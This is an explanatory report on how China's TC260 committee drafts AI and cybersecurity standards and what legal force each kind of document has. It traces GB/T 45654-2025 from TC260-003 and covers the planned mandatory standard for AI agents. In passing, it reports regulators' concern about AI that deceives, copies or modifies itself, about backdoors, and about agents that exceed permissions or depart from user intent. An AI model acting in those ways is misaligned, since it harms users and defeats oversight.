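# How China's TC260 Makes Its Standards, and What Force They Have for AI Providers

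## What does TC260 issue, and what force does each document have in law?

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts China's national standards for cybersecurity, data security and, in recent years, the safety of artificial intelligence. Until early 2024 it was called the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, and older documents still carry that name. By April 2026 it had published more than 400 national standards and had over 80 others in preparation, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). The European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and three European standards bodies fund SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, to follow Chinese standards work. The same TC260 document may have "safety" or "security" in its English title, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both.

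Few of TC260's documents are binding by themselves, and one of the most important for AI companies is not a national standard. The committee published TC260-003, *Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, under its own name in early 2024. It supports the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, binding but fairly general rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other departments in 2023. No statute requires companies to follow TC260-003, but in practice it came to determine what they must test before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. This is partly because of who runs the committee and partly because of the legal force Chinese law gives each kind of document.

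### Who does what

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), manages the national standards system. SESEC's *China Standardization* (2026) reports that the system has more than 50,000 national standards and more than 1,330 national technical committees, including TC260.

SAMR's Administrative Measures for National Standards have been in force since March 2023. Under Article 8, as translated in SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards (2022)* (2022), the SAC approves the projects for all national standards and numbers the finished texts. Ministries and other central departments propose mandatory standards and organize their drafting. Technical committees draft and review recommended standards on the SAC's authority. For mandatory standards, the responsible department "may entrust" a committee with the drafting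 and technical review, under Article 16 of the Standardization Law, in the Chinese text of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017). TC260 therefore needs approval from above before a text it drafts can become a national standard.

The CAC has no general authority over standards, but it has strong influence over TC260. Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, spoke as TC260's chairman at its plenary session in Zhuhai on 31 March 2026, according to the agenda published by SESEC (2026). SAMR's speaker was a deputy head of department. TC260 writes the tests for generative AI services, and the CAC runs the filing procedure through which a provider submits a service before offering it to the public. Wang's position adds nothing to the legal force of a TC260 paper, but it gives companies a reason to expect that the regulator agrees with the paper.

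TC260's secretariat sits at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which is also the secretariat of TC28, the national committee for general information technology standards. TC28 has its own AI program, covering areas such as smart devices and the connection of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves), so a Chinese AI standard may not be a TC260 standard even if CESI handled the paperwork.

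In April 2026, TC260 had nine groups below its plenary: seven numbered working groups, for fields such as cryptography, communications and data security, a special group on emerging technologies, and a study group on international standards. AI has had its own group, WG9, only since that spring's meetings. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs it, and SESEC counted 89 member organizations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. Earlier AI work went through the emerging technologies group. The drafters of the national standard on generative AI services reported to that group in May 2024, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). Some AI projects still belong to other groups. In 2026, the data security group, WG8, took up proposals on how agents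 process data and on the personal information of AI users.

### Five kinds of document

The 2022 Measures set the codes GB, GB/T and GB/Z for documents in the national system. GB is short for *guobiao*, "national standard". Papers whose numbers begin with TC260 come directly from the committee or its secretariat, without going through that system.

| Document | Number format | Who approves or issues it | AI example | Force in law |
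|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB, serial number, year | The State Council, or a body it authorizes | GB 45438-2025, labeling of AI-generated content | Binding; nobody may provide a non-compliant product or service |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T, serial number, year | The SAC | GB/T 45654-2025, basic security requirements for generative AI services | The state encourages its use; it binds only through some further act |
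| Guidance document | GB/Z, serial number, year | National authorities (for this example, SAMR and two ministries) | GB/Z 177-2026, intelligence grades for AI devices | Non-binding |
| Technical document | TC260, serial number | TC260 | TC260-003, basic security requirements for generative AI services | Non-binding, and not a national standard |
| Practice guide | TC260-PG, year and serial number, letter | TC260's secretariat | TC260-PG-202515A, emergency response for generative AI services | Non-binding, and not a national standard |

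About one in twenty of China's national standards is mandatory. Article 10 of the Standardization Law, in SESEC's *Standardization Law of People’s Republic of China* (2017), limits mandatory standards to health, the safety of life and property, national security, ecological safety and the basic needs of economic and social management. Under Article 36 of the Measures, products and services that do not comply with them "shall not be manufactured, sold, imported, or provided". "Provided" is the verb that matters for an online AI service, which nobody manufactures or imports in the ordinary sense. A company that breaks the rule faces civil liability, penalties under product quality, import inspection and consumer protection law, an entry in its credit record and, if the breach amounts to a crime, prosecution.

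Under Article 2 of the law, the state only "encourages" the adoption of recommended standards. Article 36 of the Measures extends this encouragement to infrastructure construction, basic public services, social governance and government procurement. Neither text sets a penalty for ignoring a GB/T standard. Article 21 of the law does prohibit a recommended standard from setting lower requirements than the relevant mandatory one.

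A draft practice guide on the safe use of AI, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), reflects this difference in its verbs. Where AI services can influence public opinion, its notes call on organizations to "satisfy" the requirements of GB 45438-2025, the mandatory labeling standard. They use only "refer to" for GB/T 45654-2025, which covers the security of generative AI services far more broadly.

GB/Z documents are easy to confuse with TC260 technical documents, mainly because the full title of a GB/Z in the Measures is "guidance technical document for national standardization", which English writers often shorten. Article 17 provides for a GB/Z where a technology is still developing and needs guidance, or where a project has value for standardization. A GB/Z has a national number and belongs to the national system. Any committee can produce one, and TC260 did so in 2023 with GB/Z 42885-2023, on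 sharing cybersecurity information. SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists no other GB/Z since the start of 2023, and this one doesn't concern AI. The AI examples were discussed in TC28: GB/Z 177-2026, which grades the intelligence of phones, computers, televisions and smart glasses, and GB/Z 185-2026, on connecting agents to one another.

A TC260 technical document, by contrast, has no national number and needs no approval from the SAC. Geopolitechs describes these documents as preparatory material for national standards, or as interim "quasi-standards" where no national standard exists yet. TC260-003 served both purposes. It was issued in 2024, when there was no national standard, and became the basis for the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025.

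The two kinds of document also develop in similar ways, which adds to the confusion. GB/Z documents used to get little attention because they were not binding, but according to SESEC's *China Standardisation Newsletter* (2026), they increasingly lead to GB or GB/T standards and may become the basis for market access conditions. SESEC advises foreign companies not to judge a Chinese standard by its current class alone. This is sensible business advice, but what the law requires today still depends on the standard's class.

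TC260-005, *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, appeared on 19 May 2026 and is a much softer technical document than TC260-003. It sets out nine principles, including fairness, privacy and human control, and gives advice to developers, service providers and users, but it creates no new rules. According to the committee's own explanation (SESEC, *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005*, 2026), regulators and third-party institutions may also use the guidelines as a reference. SESEC calls the document a "practice guideline", but its number, which is a safer guide than the English label, has no PG in it and puts it in the same series as TC260-003.

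Practice guides come from the secretariat and are the least formal of the documents. Their standard preface uses the same problematic phrase, "standards-related technical documents", to describe them. It gives their purpose as publicizing cybersecurity standards and knowledge and to "provide guidance on standardization practice", and does not say that they are binding. According to its scope section, the draft guide on the safe use of AI can serve as a reference for regulators and testing bodies, much like TC260-005.

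A few TC260 publications fall outside all five classes. The secretariat issues research reports under the prefix TC260-TR. One of these, *网络安全标准化技术研究报告* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026), surveys the security of AI-driven industrial robots and suggests directions for future standards. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 is a policy paper that classifies risks and countermeasures. These texts are useful as signs of what TC260 may standardize next, but a company cannot meaningfully comply with them.

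### How many AI documents there are

In early 2025, when TC260 was collecting comments on a plan for its AI standards, SESEC (2025) counted 12 recommended national standards, one technical document and three practice guides on AI security. No mandatory standard had been published yet, but one was in preparation, along with six more recommended standards and another guide.

All of those figures have since gone up. The mandatory standard appeared as GB 45438-2025. SESEC's April 2026 list also has four newer recommended standards with AI in the title, on generative AI services, training data, data annotation and computing platforms. That makes at least 16, and more counting related subjects such as automated decision-making. With TC260-005, there are at least two technical documents. There are probably at least five practice guides, since the January 2026 draft cites the emergency response guide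 and one on the security of AI accelerator chips, whose numbers suggest they came after the count. TC260 opened a consultation on another guide, on the security of interactions between AI agents, on 29 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026) records.

In April 2026, TC260 had only one binding AI standard, which covered labels. That spring, WG9 was considering two more mandatory projects, one for AI services that imitate human personalities and one for agent applications.

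### When a recommended standard becomes binding

NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* gives the November 2017 revision as the law's current text. Nothing in that text makes a recommended standard (GB/T) mandatory (GB) because many companies use it or a regulator favors it. A recommended standard can still create duties if a contract requires it, a company declares that it follows it, or a binding rule refers to it.

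The law barely covers contracts. Article 26 leaves the technical requirements for exported products and services to the parties' agreement, and no matching clause covers sales within China. Two Chinese companies can still write GB/T 45654-2025 into a contract, such as one between a model developer and a firm that builds an app on the model. One party then owes the other a contractual duty to follow the standard, but the CAC gains no new power over either.

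Article 27 of the law requires companies to disclose the number and name of the mandatory, recommended, association or enterprise standards they follow. Their products and services must then meet the technical requirements of the standards they disclosed, and under Article 36 of the law a company that falls short is liable in civil law. A provider that announces that its chatbot follows GB/T 45654-2025 therefore takes on an obligation it could have avoided. This obligation is weaker than one under a mandatory standard, because Article 37's administrative penalties and credit records apply only to breaches of mandatory standards.

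Article 27 does not list committee technical documents. On a plain reading, a company would therefore not incur this liability by declaring that its service follows TC260-003, unless it had adopted the text as its own enterprise standard, which Article 19 would allow.

Reference in a law or regulation is the route with the widest reach. Chinese legal scholars who have written about it start from the premise that no standard, even a mandatory one, has legal force of its own. Chen (2022), in *作为规范的技术标准及其与法律的关系*, argues that a mandatory standard gets its effect from provisions of public law. Chen and Liu (2024), in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard*, agree. They argue that a mandatory standard contains technical requirements but no legal rights or duties, and that its compulsory effect is an "external constraint" that the law supplies. If they are right, GB and GB/T standards differ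 less than they seem to. The Standardization Law supplies the constraint for every GB standard, and another rule could supply it for a particular GB/T.

How a rule should cite a standard is less settled. *Theories Interpretation, Operational Mechanisms, and Institutional Prospects of Standards Cited in Regulations* (Li and Cui, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect citation, and argues that rule-makers should evaluate a standard and consider the effect of citing it before they do so. It finds China's arrangements for this incomplete. *Feasible Connection between National Standards and Novel Laws* (Tang and Wu, 2026) favors "limited reference", in which a standard may supply only the definitions, methods and conclusions that a legal provision needs. Its test case is GB/T 43697-2024, a TC260 standard on classifying and grading data.

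The Interim Measures of 2023 contain no such clear reference for generative AI. Article 17 requires providers whose services can sway public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with national regulations", as summarized in SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024). The article could not have named TC260-003, which did not yet exist. SESEC matched the articles of the Interim Measures with the TC260 standards then in preparation and judged those standards "highly likely to become mandatory regulatory requirements in the future". Most of them came out in 2025 as GB/T standards, which are formally recommendations.

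## How does a proposal become a national standard?

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022) set separate procedures for recommended and mandatory standards. Nearly all of TC260's AI standards have gone through the procedure for recommended standards. GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard on generative AI services that was developed from TC260-003, is a good example because its consultation draft and final text are both public.

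### From proposal to project plan

Government departments, companies, social organizations, public institutions and individual citizens may all propose a recommended standard to a ministry, to the SAC or directly to the technical committee. At this stage, the proposal needs only a title and a short case for the standard's necessity and feasibility, according to *Analysis of the National Standards Management System and Mechanism* by Che, Du and Pang (2024) of the China National Institute of Standardization. The committee then assesses whether the subject belongs to its field, whether the standard is technically and economically workable, and how it would fit with existing laws and standards.

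If the committee wants to go ahead, all its members vote on the application. The ministry or industry association that oversees the committee, if there is one, reviews the application before the committee files it with the SAC. At this stage the application must include a draft of the standard, not just a title. A specialist review body checks the application for completeness and overlap with other standards, and a panel of experts then judges the technical content and its fit with policy. The SAC posts the planned project on the national standards platform for comment, generally for at least 30 days. It then either issues a project plan or rejects the application with reasons.

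Once the plan is issued, the committee generally has 18 months to submit a finished text for approval, and the SAC can extend this once, by up to six months. Che and colleagues therefore advise committees to do their technical comparisons and tests before they apply. If committees follow this advice, much of a standard may be settled before outsiders see it. The 30-day notice usually gives only a project's purpose, scope and main technical content, and the full text comes out later.

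### Drafting, comment and vote

The committee next sets up a drafting group, which must be "professional and broadly representative" under Article 26 of the Measures. TC260 had already made its own rules for these groups, which SESEC (2019) published in English. Under those rules, a lead organization took charge of each standard and had 30 days to call for participants, through the TC260 website among other channels. Only members of TC260's working groups could take part. The lead organization had to hold a drafting meeting at least every two months and circulate the text a week beforehand. A participant that missed two meetings in a row, or changed its delegates more than three times, counted as having withdrawn. To take part, a company therefore needed staff who could follow one document for a year or more, which is easier for a large company than a small one.

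The drafting group produces a draft for comment and an explanatory document. The document must cover the reasons for the main requirements, any tests, a comparison with similar foreign or international standards, and how serious disagreements were handled. The committee publishes both, generally allowing at least 60 days for comments, and sends the draft to all its members. The drafters then work through the comments and prepare a draft for review. Under TC260's 2019 rules, participants also had to test, after the comment period, whether the standard worked in practice, and the lead organization reported the results to the secretariat.

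The committee must review this draft at a meeting. It can meet online, but the 2022 Measures ended the older practice of review by correspondence, which gave members no chance to debate. The committee's vote follows Article 20 of the SAC's separate rules for technical committees. The three-quarters majority in the Measures applies only to the expert groups of at least 15 people that review a standard where no committee exists. According to Che and colleagues, that threshold is stricter than the one for committees because a small expert group can reach agreement more easily.

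Drafters who sit on the committee must take part in its review and vote, but drafters may not serve on an expert group. This matters for TC260 because its secretariat is at CESI, the first organization listed as a drafter of GB/T 45654-2025. The committee's breadth, rather than the exclusion of drafters from the vote, is meant to make the review fair.

A draft that fails goes back for changes, and the committee can ask to end the project if its members cannot agree. If the draft passes, the committee sends the SAC a draft for approval, the explanation, the minutes of the meeting and a summary of the comments. The review body checks the procedure and the text once more. The SAC then approves, numbers and announces the standard. Within five years, the committee should generally review the standard and recommend that the SAC keep, revise or repeal it. For GB/T 45654-2025, that review would be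 due by about April 2030. That is a long time for a document about generative AI, but the standard can be revised earlier.

### GB/T 45654-2025 from first draft to entry into force

Work on the standard began in June 2023, a month before the Interim Measures came out. According to Geopolitechs, a drafting group studied the technology, its uses and its security needs, and wrote a preliminary draft. In August and September, the drafters reported to TC260's big data security group and to a meeting of experts reviewing that year's second batch of cybersecurity projects.

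On 11 May 2024 the drafters reported to the emerging technologies group, which discussed the draft and agreed to open it to public comment. The Measures don't include this working-group review, which comes from TC260's own division into working groups. After some final changes, the consultation ran for 60 days, the normal minimum, from 23 May to 22 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

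SAMR and the SAC issued the standard on 25 April 2025, nine months after comments closed, and it took effect on 1 November. The period of just over six months between those two dates fits the usual transition period for recommended standards. But TC260 did not post the text on its website until 30 June, so a company that had not helped to write it had about four months to prepare.

### What changed in the text

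The national standard keeps most of TC260-003, including the list of 31 risks that companies must test for. Comparing three texts shows the main differences, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated all three: TC260-003, which is TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024); the consultation draft, SAMR and the SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024); and the final standard, SAMR and the SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

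| Subject | TC260-003, February 2024 | Draft for comment, May 2024 | Final text, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services built on another company's foundation model | The model must be one already filed with the authorities | No such rule | No such rule |
| Users who keep entering illegal content | Suspend service after three entries in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and announces its own limit | As in the draft |
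| AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself | Providers must exercise caution | No mention | No mention |
| Supply chain for chips and software | Provider must assess its security | Provider must assess its security | No such rule |
| Copyright in training data | Provider must look for infringement risks before training | As in TC260-003 | General duty not to infringe |

The rule on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their services, was the most important commercially. It forbade Chinese companies to adapt a foreign open model, such as Meta's Llama 3, for a public service unless that model had gone through filing in China. Geopolitechs attributes the rule's removal to criticism from China's AI industry and from experts, and concludes that providers became free to use such models. The final text shows only that the standard no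 longer forbids it. Providers "should" still disclose which foundation model they use, but this is optional in the standard's compliance test. The standard does not settle whether the CAC will accept a particular service for filing.

The drafters had already removed the rule when the consultation opened, so if industry criticism caused the change, it did not reach them through formal public comment. Many Chinese AI companies were in the drafting group and could have objected there.

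The consultation draft still had a supply-chain clause, which required providers to assess the chips, software, tools and computing power they used, especially whether supply would continue. The draft also recommended using chips that could check the integrity of their own software at start-up. The final text drops both and keeps only the next item in that section, on separating the computers used for training from those that run the finished model. Public comments may have led to this change, since it came after the public could comment, but the timing alone does not prove it.

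The loss of the passage on long-term risks may matter more for AI safety in the narrower sense. TC260-003 told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. It named deception, self-replication, self-modification, and the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The passage set no test or threshold, which may explain why the drafters left it out of a standard designed for checking compliance. Without it, GB/T 45654-2025 mostly covers harmful or illegal content, data rights and how the service is run.

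Elsewhere the final text became more demanding. It requires providers to check their models regularly for backdoors, hidden behavior that a particular input can trigger. A new section covers models that run on a user's own device, where the provider cannot monitor every exchange. These models must have a security module that reviews generated content and keeps logs, and the provider must send out updates when the device is online.

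The final standard also expanded a list of "key points" for assessment into a test manual that gives a method, an expected result and a pass-or-fail rule for each item. An assessor tests the model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, with at least 300 questions of each kind. The consultation draft had the same numbers, but only in an appendix "for reference". The final text moved the 90% requirement into the main body and left the refusal rates in the appendix.

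### How the mandatory route differs

For a mandatory standard, a ministry or other central department takes the technical committee's place. Only such a department can apply for the project, and it also runs the consultation. It can entrust the drafting and review to a committee like TC260, but Che and colleagues regard the committee's work as technical advice, not delegated lawmaking. The SAC decides whether to start the project and checks the result. It usually also issues the standard, on the State Council's authority.

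The department has 24 months from the project plan to submit the text, which can be extended by 12 months. Companies usually get a year to adapt after the standard is published, twice as long as for a recommended standard. China must also notify the World Trade Organization (WTO) of some drafts, which gives foreign governments a chance to object. According to Che and colleagues, notification is required when a standard would significantly affect other members' trade and either departs from the relevant international standard or does not adopt one. Any separate rules for mandatory standards prevail over the 2022 Measures where the two differ.

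TC260's working group on AI, WG9, has been working on a mandatory standard, *Basic Requirements for the Security of Intelligent Agent Applications*. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) reports that the SAC issued the project plan, number 20263116-Q-252, in July 2026. The CAC is in charge, and the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile leads the drafting with CESI and CNCERT, the national center for responding to computer emergencies. The change to the mandatory route has put a new department in charge, but some of the drafters are the same. CESI and CNCERT were also the first two organizations listed as drafters of GB/T 45654-2025.

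The standard will cover agent products and services offered to the public. A version discussed at WG9's spring 2026 meeting applied to agents in the cloud or on devices such as phones, computers and wearables, if they could use system or local tools to carry out a user's request. SESEC lists its main subjects as identification, permissions, the use of tools and data, logs, human intervention in high-risk operations and emergency shutdown. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties. A WTO notification seems likely, since the standard would apply to foreign phones and computers sold in China and Xinhua presents it as the first mandatory standard of its kind in the world.

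Some in WG9 did not want the standard to be mandatory. They argued that the definition of an agent was still unclear, that the technology was immature, and that binding rules could hold back innovation. These objections are serious because a mandatory standard decides whether a product may be sold at all. If it is badly drafted, providers are bound by it until the authorities amend it, whereas they can depart from a recommended standard, at least in law. The argument for making the standard mandatory is that agents act as well as produce text. Xinhua's report lists leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misused tools and departures from the user's intentions as present threats.

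WG9 discussed the standard's progress again on 18 July 2026. By the end of that month, the project had been formally approved and drafting had begun, but the public consultation had not. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* links the project to TC260's newly published draft guide on interactions between agents, which can reach companies much sooner. Under the normal limit, the CAC has until about July 2028 to submit the mandatory standard for approval, or a year longer with an extension. It may need less time, as WG9's leaders expected the other mandatory AI project, on services that imitate human personalities, to be approved in April 2027, a year after the CAC published its regulation on the same subject.

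At the July meeting, WG9's members also voted on moving six GB/Z guidance documents to the public comment stage, according to the news account *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026). The documents apply general AI safety requirements to the use of AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services.

### Can foreign companies take part, and do comments get answers?

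The written membership rules are fairly open to foreign companies, though these companies have long complained that Chinese standards committees shut them out and leave their comments unanswered. A national committee needs at least 25 members from different interest groups, and each must work for a legal entity established in China and have its support, according to the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*. A foreign company can meet that condition only through a legal entity in China, such as a subsidiary. Several foreign companies' subsidiaries already belong to WG9.

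Membership of a working group does not guarantee a part in writing a given standard. GB/T 45654-2025 lists 41 drafting organizations in its final text, none of them recognizably foreign. They include universities, state institutes and Chinese companies that would have to pass the standard's tests, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The list does not show who applied or was turned away, and foreign companies may have had little reason to spend two years on rules for services they did not offer in China.

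The committee's duties in handling comments are owed mostly to the bodies above it rather than to the people who commented. It has to process the comments it receives, and Che and colleagues explain that it accepts each one in full, in part or not at all, and gives reasons for a rejection. It records these decisions and reasons in a table, which it sends to the SAC with the draft for approval. The review body then examines how the committee dealt with serious objections. The Measures do not require the committee to publish the table or reply to the person who commented. TC260's 2019 rules also required the lead organization to communicate with those who had raised points, but that requirement appears in an article about meetings of the drafting group. A foreign company could therefore submit a careful comment and receive no reply without the committee breaching the Measures.

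The history of GB/T 45654-2025 shows that drafters do change their texts, sometimes substantially, so the consultation is more than a formality. It is much harder to show who persuaded them, because the best-explained change, on foundation models, came before the public could comment, and the drafters removed the supply-chain clause afterward without a public explanation.

The critics have stronger evidence on access to finished standards. Article 34 of the Measures requires the SAC to make the texts of national standards public. Yet CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) describes a recent "step backward in transparency", with the full texts of new generative AI standards appearing months late. By 19 December 2025, CSET had found no public copy of the final standards on data annotation and training data, which the authorities had issued in April. GB/T 45654-2025 refers providers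 to both for more detailed requirements, so a company trying to follow it closely could read the drafts of those two standards but might not have been able to find the final versions.

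## How are technical documents and practice guides made?

TC260's technical documents and its secretariat's practice guides do not go through the SAC, so they skip the notice of planned projects and the checks by the SAC's specialist review body. The main public step left is a call for comments, which is usually much shorter than the 60 days normal for a national standard.

### The rules for practice guides

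The secretariat has written rules for practice guides. It cited an interim version in a notice of 14 April 2023 inviting comments on a guide to data security risk assessment. On 21 October 2024, TC260 adopted new rules for drafting and managing the guides, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines* (2024). The secretariat cited the rules again, without the word "interim", in TC260's *关于对《网络安全标识 消费类智能门锁安全要求》等3项网络安全标准实践指南公开征求意见的通知* (2026), a notice of 20 November 2026. Neither version seems to be readily available, but the notices and the guides' prefaces show the main steps.

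The secretariat first organizes the drafting, often to help carry out a particular law or standard. The three guides in the November 2026 notice cover smart door locks, smart speakers and children's smartwatches, and support a new cybersecurity label for such products. *TC260 Released Three Draft Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026), by the US technology trade group USITO, lists three others that support GB 46864-2025, a mandatory standard on wiping data from devices.

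The secretariat then posts a draft with a deadline for comments, which go to a named contact. In both the 2023 and 2026 notices, the contact has a CESI email address. The secretariat then publishes the guide under a number, such as TC260-PG-20233A for a 2023 guide on labeling AI-generated content. The notices don't mention a vote by TC260's members or a published response to comments. The rules may require one or both, but outsiders can't easily check.

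| Draft practice guide | Comment period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Data security risk assessment | 14 April to 2 May 2023 | 18 days |
| Data security on academic service platforms | 30 September to 14 October 2024 | 14 days |
| Wiping data from devices (three guides) | 3 to 17 July 2026 | 14 days |
| Interaction between AI agents | 29 July to 12 August 2026 | 14 days |
| Labels for locks, speakers and watches (three guides) | 20 November to 20 December 2026 | 30 days |

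Two weeks is very little time for a company that has to translate a draft, consult its engineers and agree on a position. For the guide on academic platforms, the two weeks also included China's week-long National Day holiday. Digital Policy Alert's *Closes consultation on Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2024) records that TC260 adopted that guide only on 16 September 2025, 11 months after comments closed, so a longer comment period would have delayed the final text very little.

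### TC260-003: from draft to final text in 141 days

TC260 released its draft of TC260-003 on 11 October 2023, three months after the Interim Measures came out. The draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), was already detailed. It required providers to blacklist any source of training data with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" information. They also had to give users an option to keep their input out of training, within four clicks of the main screen. For labeling images and videos, the draft required providers to follow TC260-PG-20233A, another non-binding TC260 document.

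The final text is dated 29 February 2024, 141 days after the draft. GB/T 45654-2025 took 11 months to go from consultation draft to publication.

The document became stricter after the draft. CSET points out that the supply-chain clause was a later addition. The rule on suspending users was also new, as the draft's section on safety measures had nothing like it. The passage on long-term risks seems to be new too, since it does not appear in the draft's general provisions or its requirements for models.

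The ban on unfiled foundation models survived this consultation, but the draft national standard, released less than three months after TC260-003, omitted it. TC260 does not seem to have amended TC260-003 before the national standard took effect, even though a committee can revise a technical document more easily than a national standard. The ban therefore stayed in TC260's published requirements for 17 months after the draft had omitted it.

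Although TC260-003 took the shorter route, its drafting group was almost as large as the national standard's. Its preface names 35 organizations, compared with 41 for the national standard. Seventeen are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu AI and Baichuan AI, and eight are universities. The others are mostly state institutes and laboratories, among them a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. As with the national standard, CESI and CNCERT are listed first and no organization is recognizably foreign. Large Chinese companies that had to meet the requirements were thus well represented in the drafting. The shorter route saved time mainly in the steps after drafting.

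### Why TC260 uses this route

TC260 usually issues these documents because a law or regulation needs technical detail before a national standard can be ready. CSET describes TC260-003 as designed to inform a future national standard. The document gave providers and regulators a common text for the 20 months until GB/T 45654-2025 took effect.

Practice guides can fill the same kind of gap. China's Personal Information Protection Law provides for certification as a way to send personal data abroad, but certifiers needed criteria. The stated purpose of TC260's April 2022 draft guide was to supply them. National standards now cover that subject (GB/T 46068) and the subjects of two 2023 guides, data security risk assessment (GB/T 45577) and labeling AI-generated content (GB 45438-2025, which is mandatory). A practice guide is sometimes an early draft of a future standard, but many guides deal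 with narrow questions that may never need one.

### Who drafts a practice guide

The 2022 and 2023 drafts named only a few bodies that had given "technical support". The preface to TC260's January 2026 draft guide on the safe use of AI lists 22 drafting organizations, followed by "and others", and 51 individual drafters.

Most of the 22 are state bodies, including CESI, CNCERT and centers that handle data or information for the health, education, emergency management and transport authorities. Another is the CAC's own Data and Technical Support Center, so the regulator's technical staff helped write a text that regulators may later use as a reference. The commercial members are two state-owned banks, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China, and six technology companies: Volcano Engine, Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group.

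TC260-003 and the 2026 guide also share seven drafters, including Yao Xiangzhen, who is listed first on both. This probably helps keep the committee's papers consistent, but it means a small group has written much of what Chinese AI companies follow.

The guide covers the life of an AI application from planning to retirement. An organization first places the application in one of five risk levels. It then assesses how mature each party's security capabilities are, and improves or replaces any party whose maturity level is below the application's risk level. Planners also have to provide for human takeover and emergency shutdown. One unusual clause encourages organizations to set up unconditional relief for victims of serious accidents, because responsibility for AI harm is hard to establish.

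The draft shows signs of haste. It refers readers to national standards for the risk levels and the maturity assessment without giving the standards' numbers. It identifies another practice guide only by the placeholder TC260-PG-AAAABB, and one note cites the data annotation standard under the number of the training data standard. Public comments can catch mistakes like the wrong number. The missing numbers are a bigger problem because an organization needs both scales to apply the guide's central rule.

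TC260 planned this guide as the general part of a series, with further guides for particular sectors. The six GB/Z documents that WG9 voted on in July 2026 cover similar topics. Bodies from five of their sectors (broadcasting, education, finance, health and emergency management) helped draft the January guide. TC260 may therefore have moved the sector guides to the national system, where they would need more approvals but would have a clearer status.

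### Guides for AI agents

AI agents are a good test of the shorter route because the products change quickly and the mandatory standard may be years away. According to MLex, the draft guide on agent interaction covers how agents deal with one another and with external tools. The secretariat published it a day after Xinhua reported the mandatory project. Digital Policy Alert lists the guide as under review since comments closed on 12 August.

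Another draft guide covers a single family of products, agents of the same class as the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. It sets out security requirements for deploying and using them, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*. A national standard would be poorly suited to this, since users may have switched to other products before it is finished.

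The agent guides could also help the drafters of the mandatory standard, if TC260 finishes the guides before the standard. Xinhua reports that the standard is meant to turn broad safety limits into requirements that testers can check, and to give regulators a legal basis for controlling market access. Companies' experience with the guides would show which requirements are workable before an unworkable one could keep a product off the market. But this depends on the secretariat collecting that experience, and its notices don't commit it to doing so.

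### TC260-005 and the status of technical documents

Technical documents do not have to contain tests. TC260-005, the ethics guidelines of May 2026, sets minimum requirements, but they are general, such as maintaining human control, preventing the misuse of data and paying attention to vulnerable groups. In its official explanation, TC260 (2026) asks developers not to focus only on performance metrics, and asks service providers to guarantee a right to opt out and collect as little data as possible. It also lists areas that need particular care, such as health, news and finance. An assessor could not easily pass or fail a company on most of these points.

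TC260 had already covered AI ethics in a practice guide, TC260-PG-20211A, which the January 2026 draft still cites. SESEC gives TC260-005 a similar label but names TC260, not its secretariat, as the issuing authority, which fits the document's technical-series number. Moving from the practice-guide series to the technical series gives AI ethics more prominence but does not make the guidance more binding.

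The numbering implies that a TC260-004 came out between TC260-003 and TC260-005, although SESEC's introduction to TC260-005 does not mention it. The "1.0" in the title of TC260-005 suggests that the committee expects to revise the text, and SESEC says it will be updated regularly.

### What the shorter route gives up

The loss of outside checks matters little for a text like TC260-005, because a company can disagree with a principle with little consequence. It matters more when another body intends to use the document for testing or certification, because the committee and its secretariat then decide what companies must show, and the SAC doesn't review whether the document is needed or how the drafters handled objections.

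The organizations involved may also have an interest in the result. The China Cybersecurity Review Technology and Certification Center gave technical support for the 2022 guide, which set criteria for certifiers. The CAC's draft labeling rules of 20 November 2026 would base smart door lock testing on the secretariat's guide, which is also still a draft. CESI, which houses the secretariat, would register the labels.

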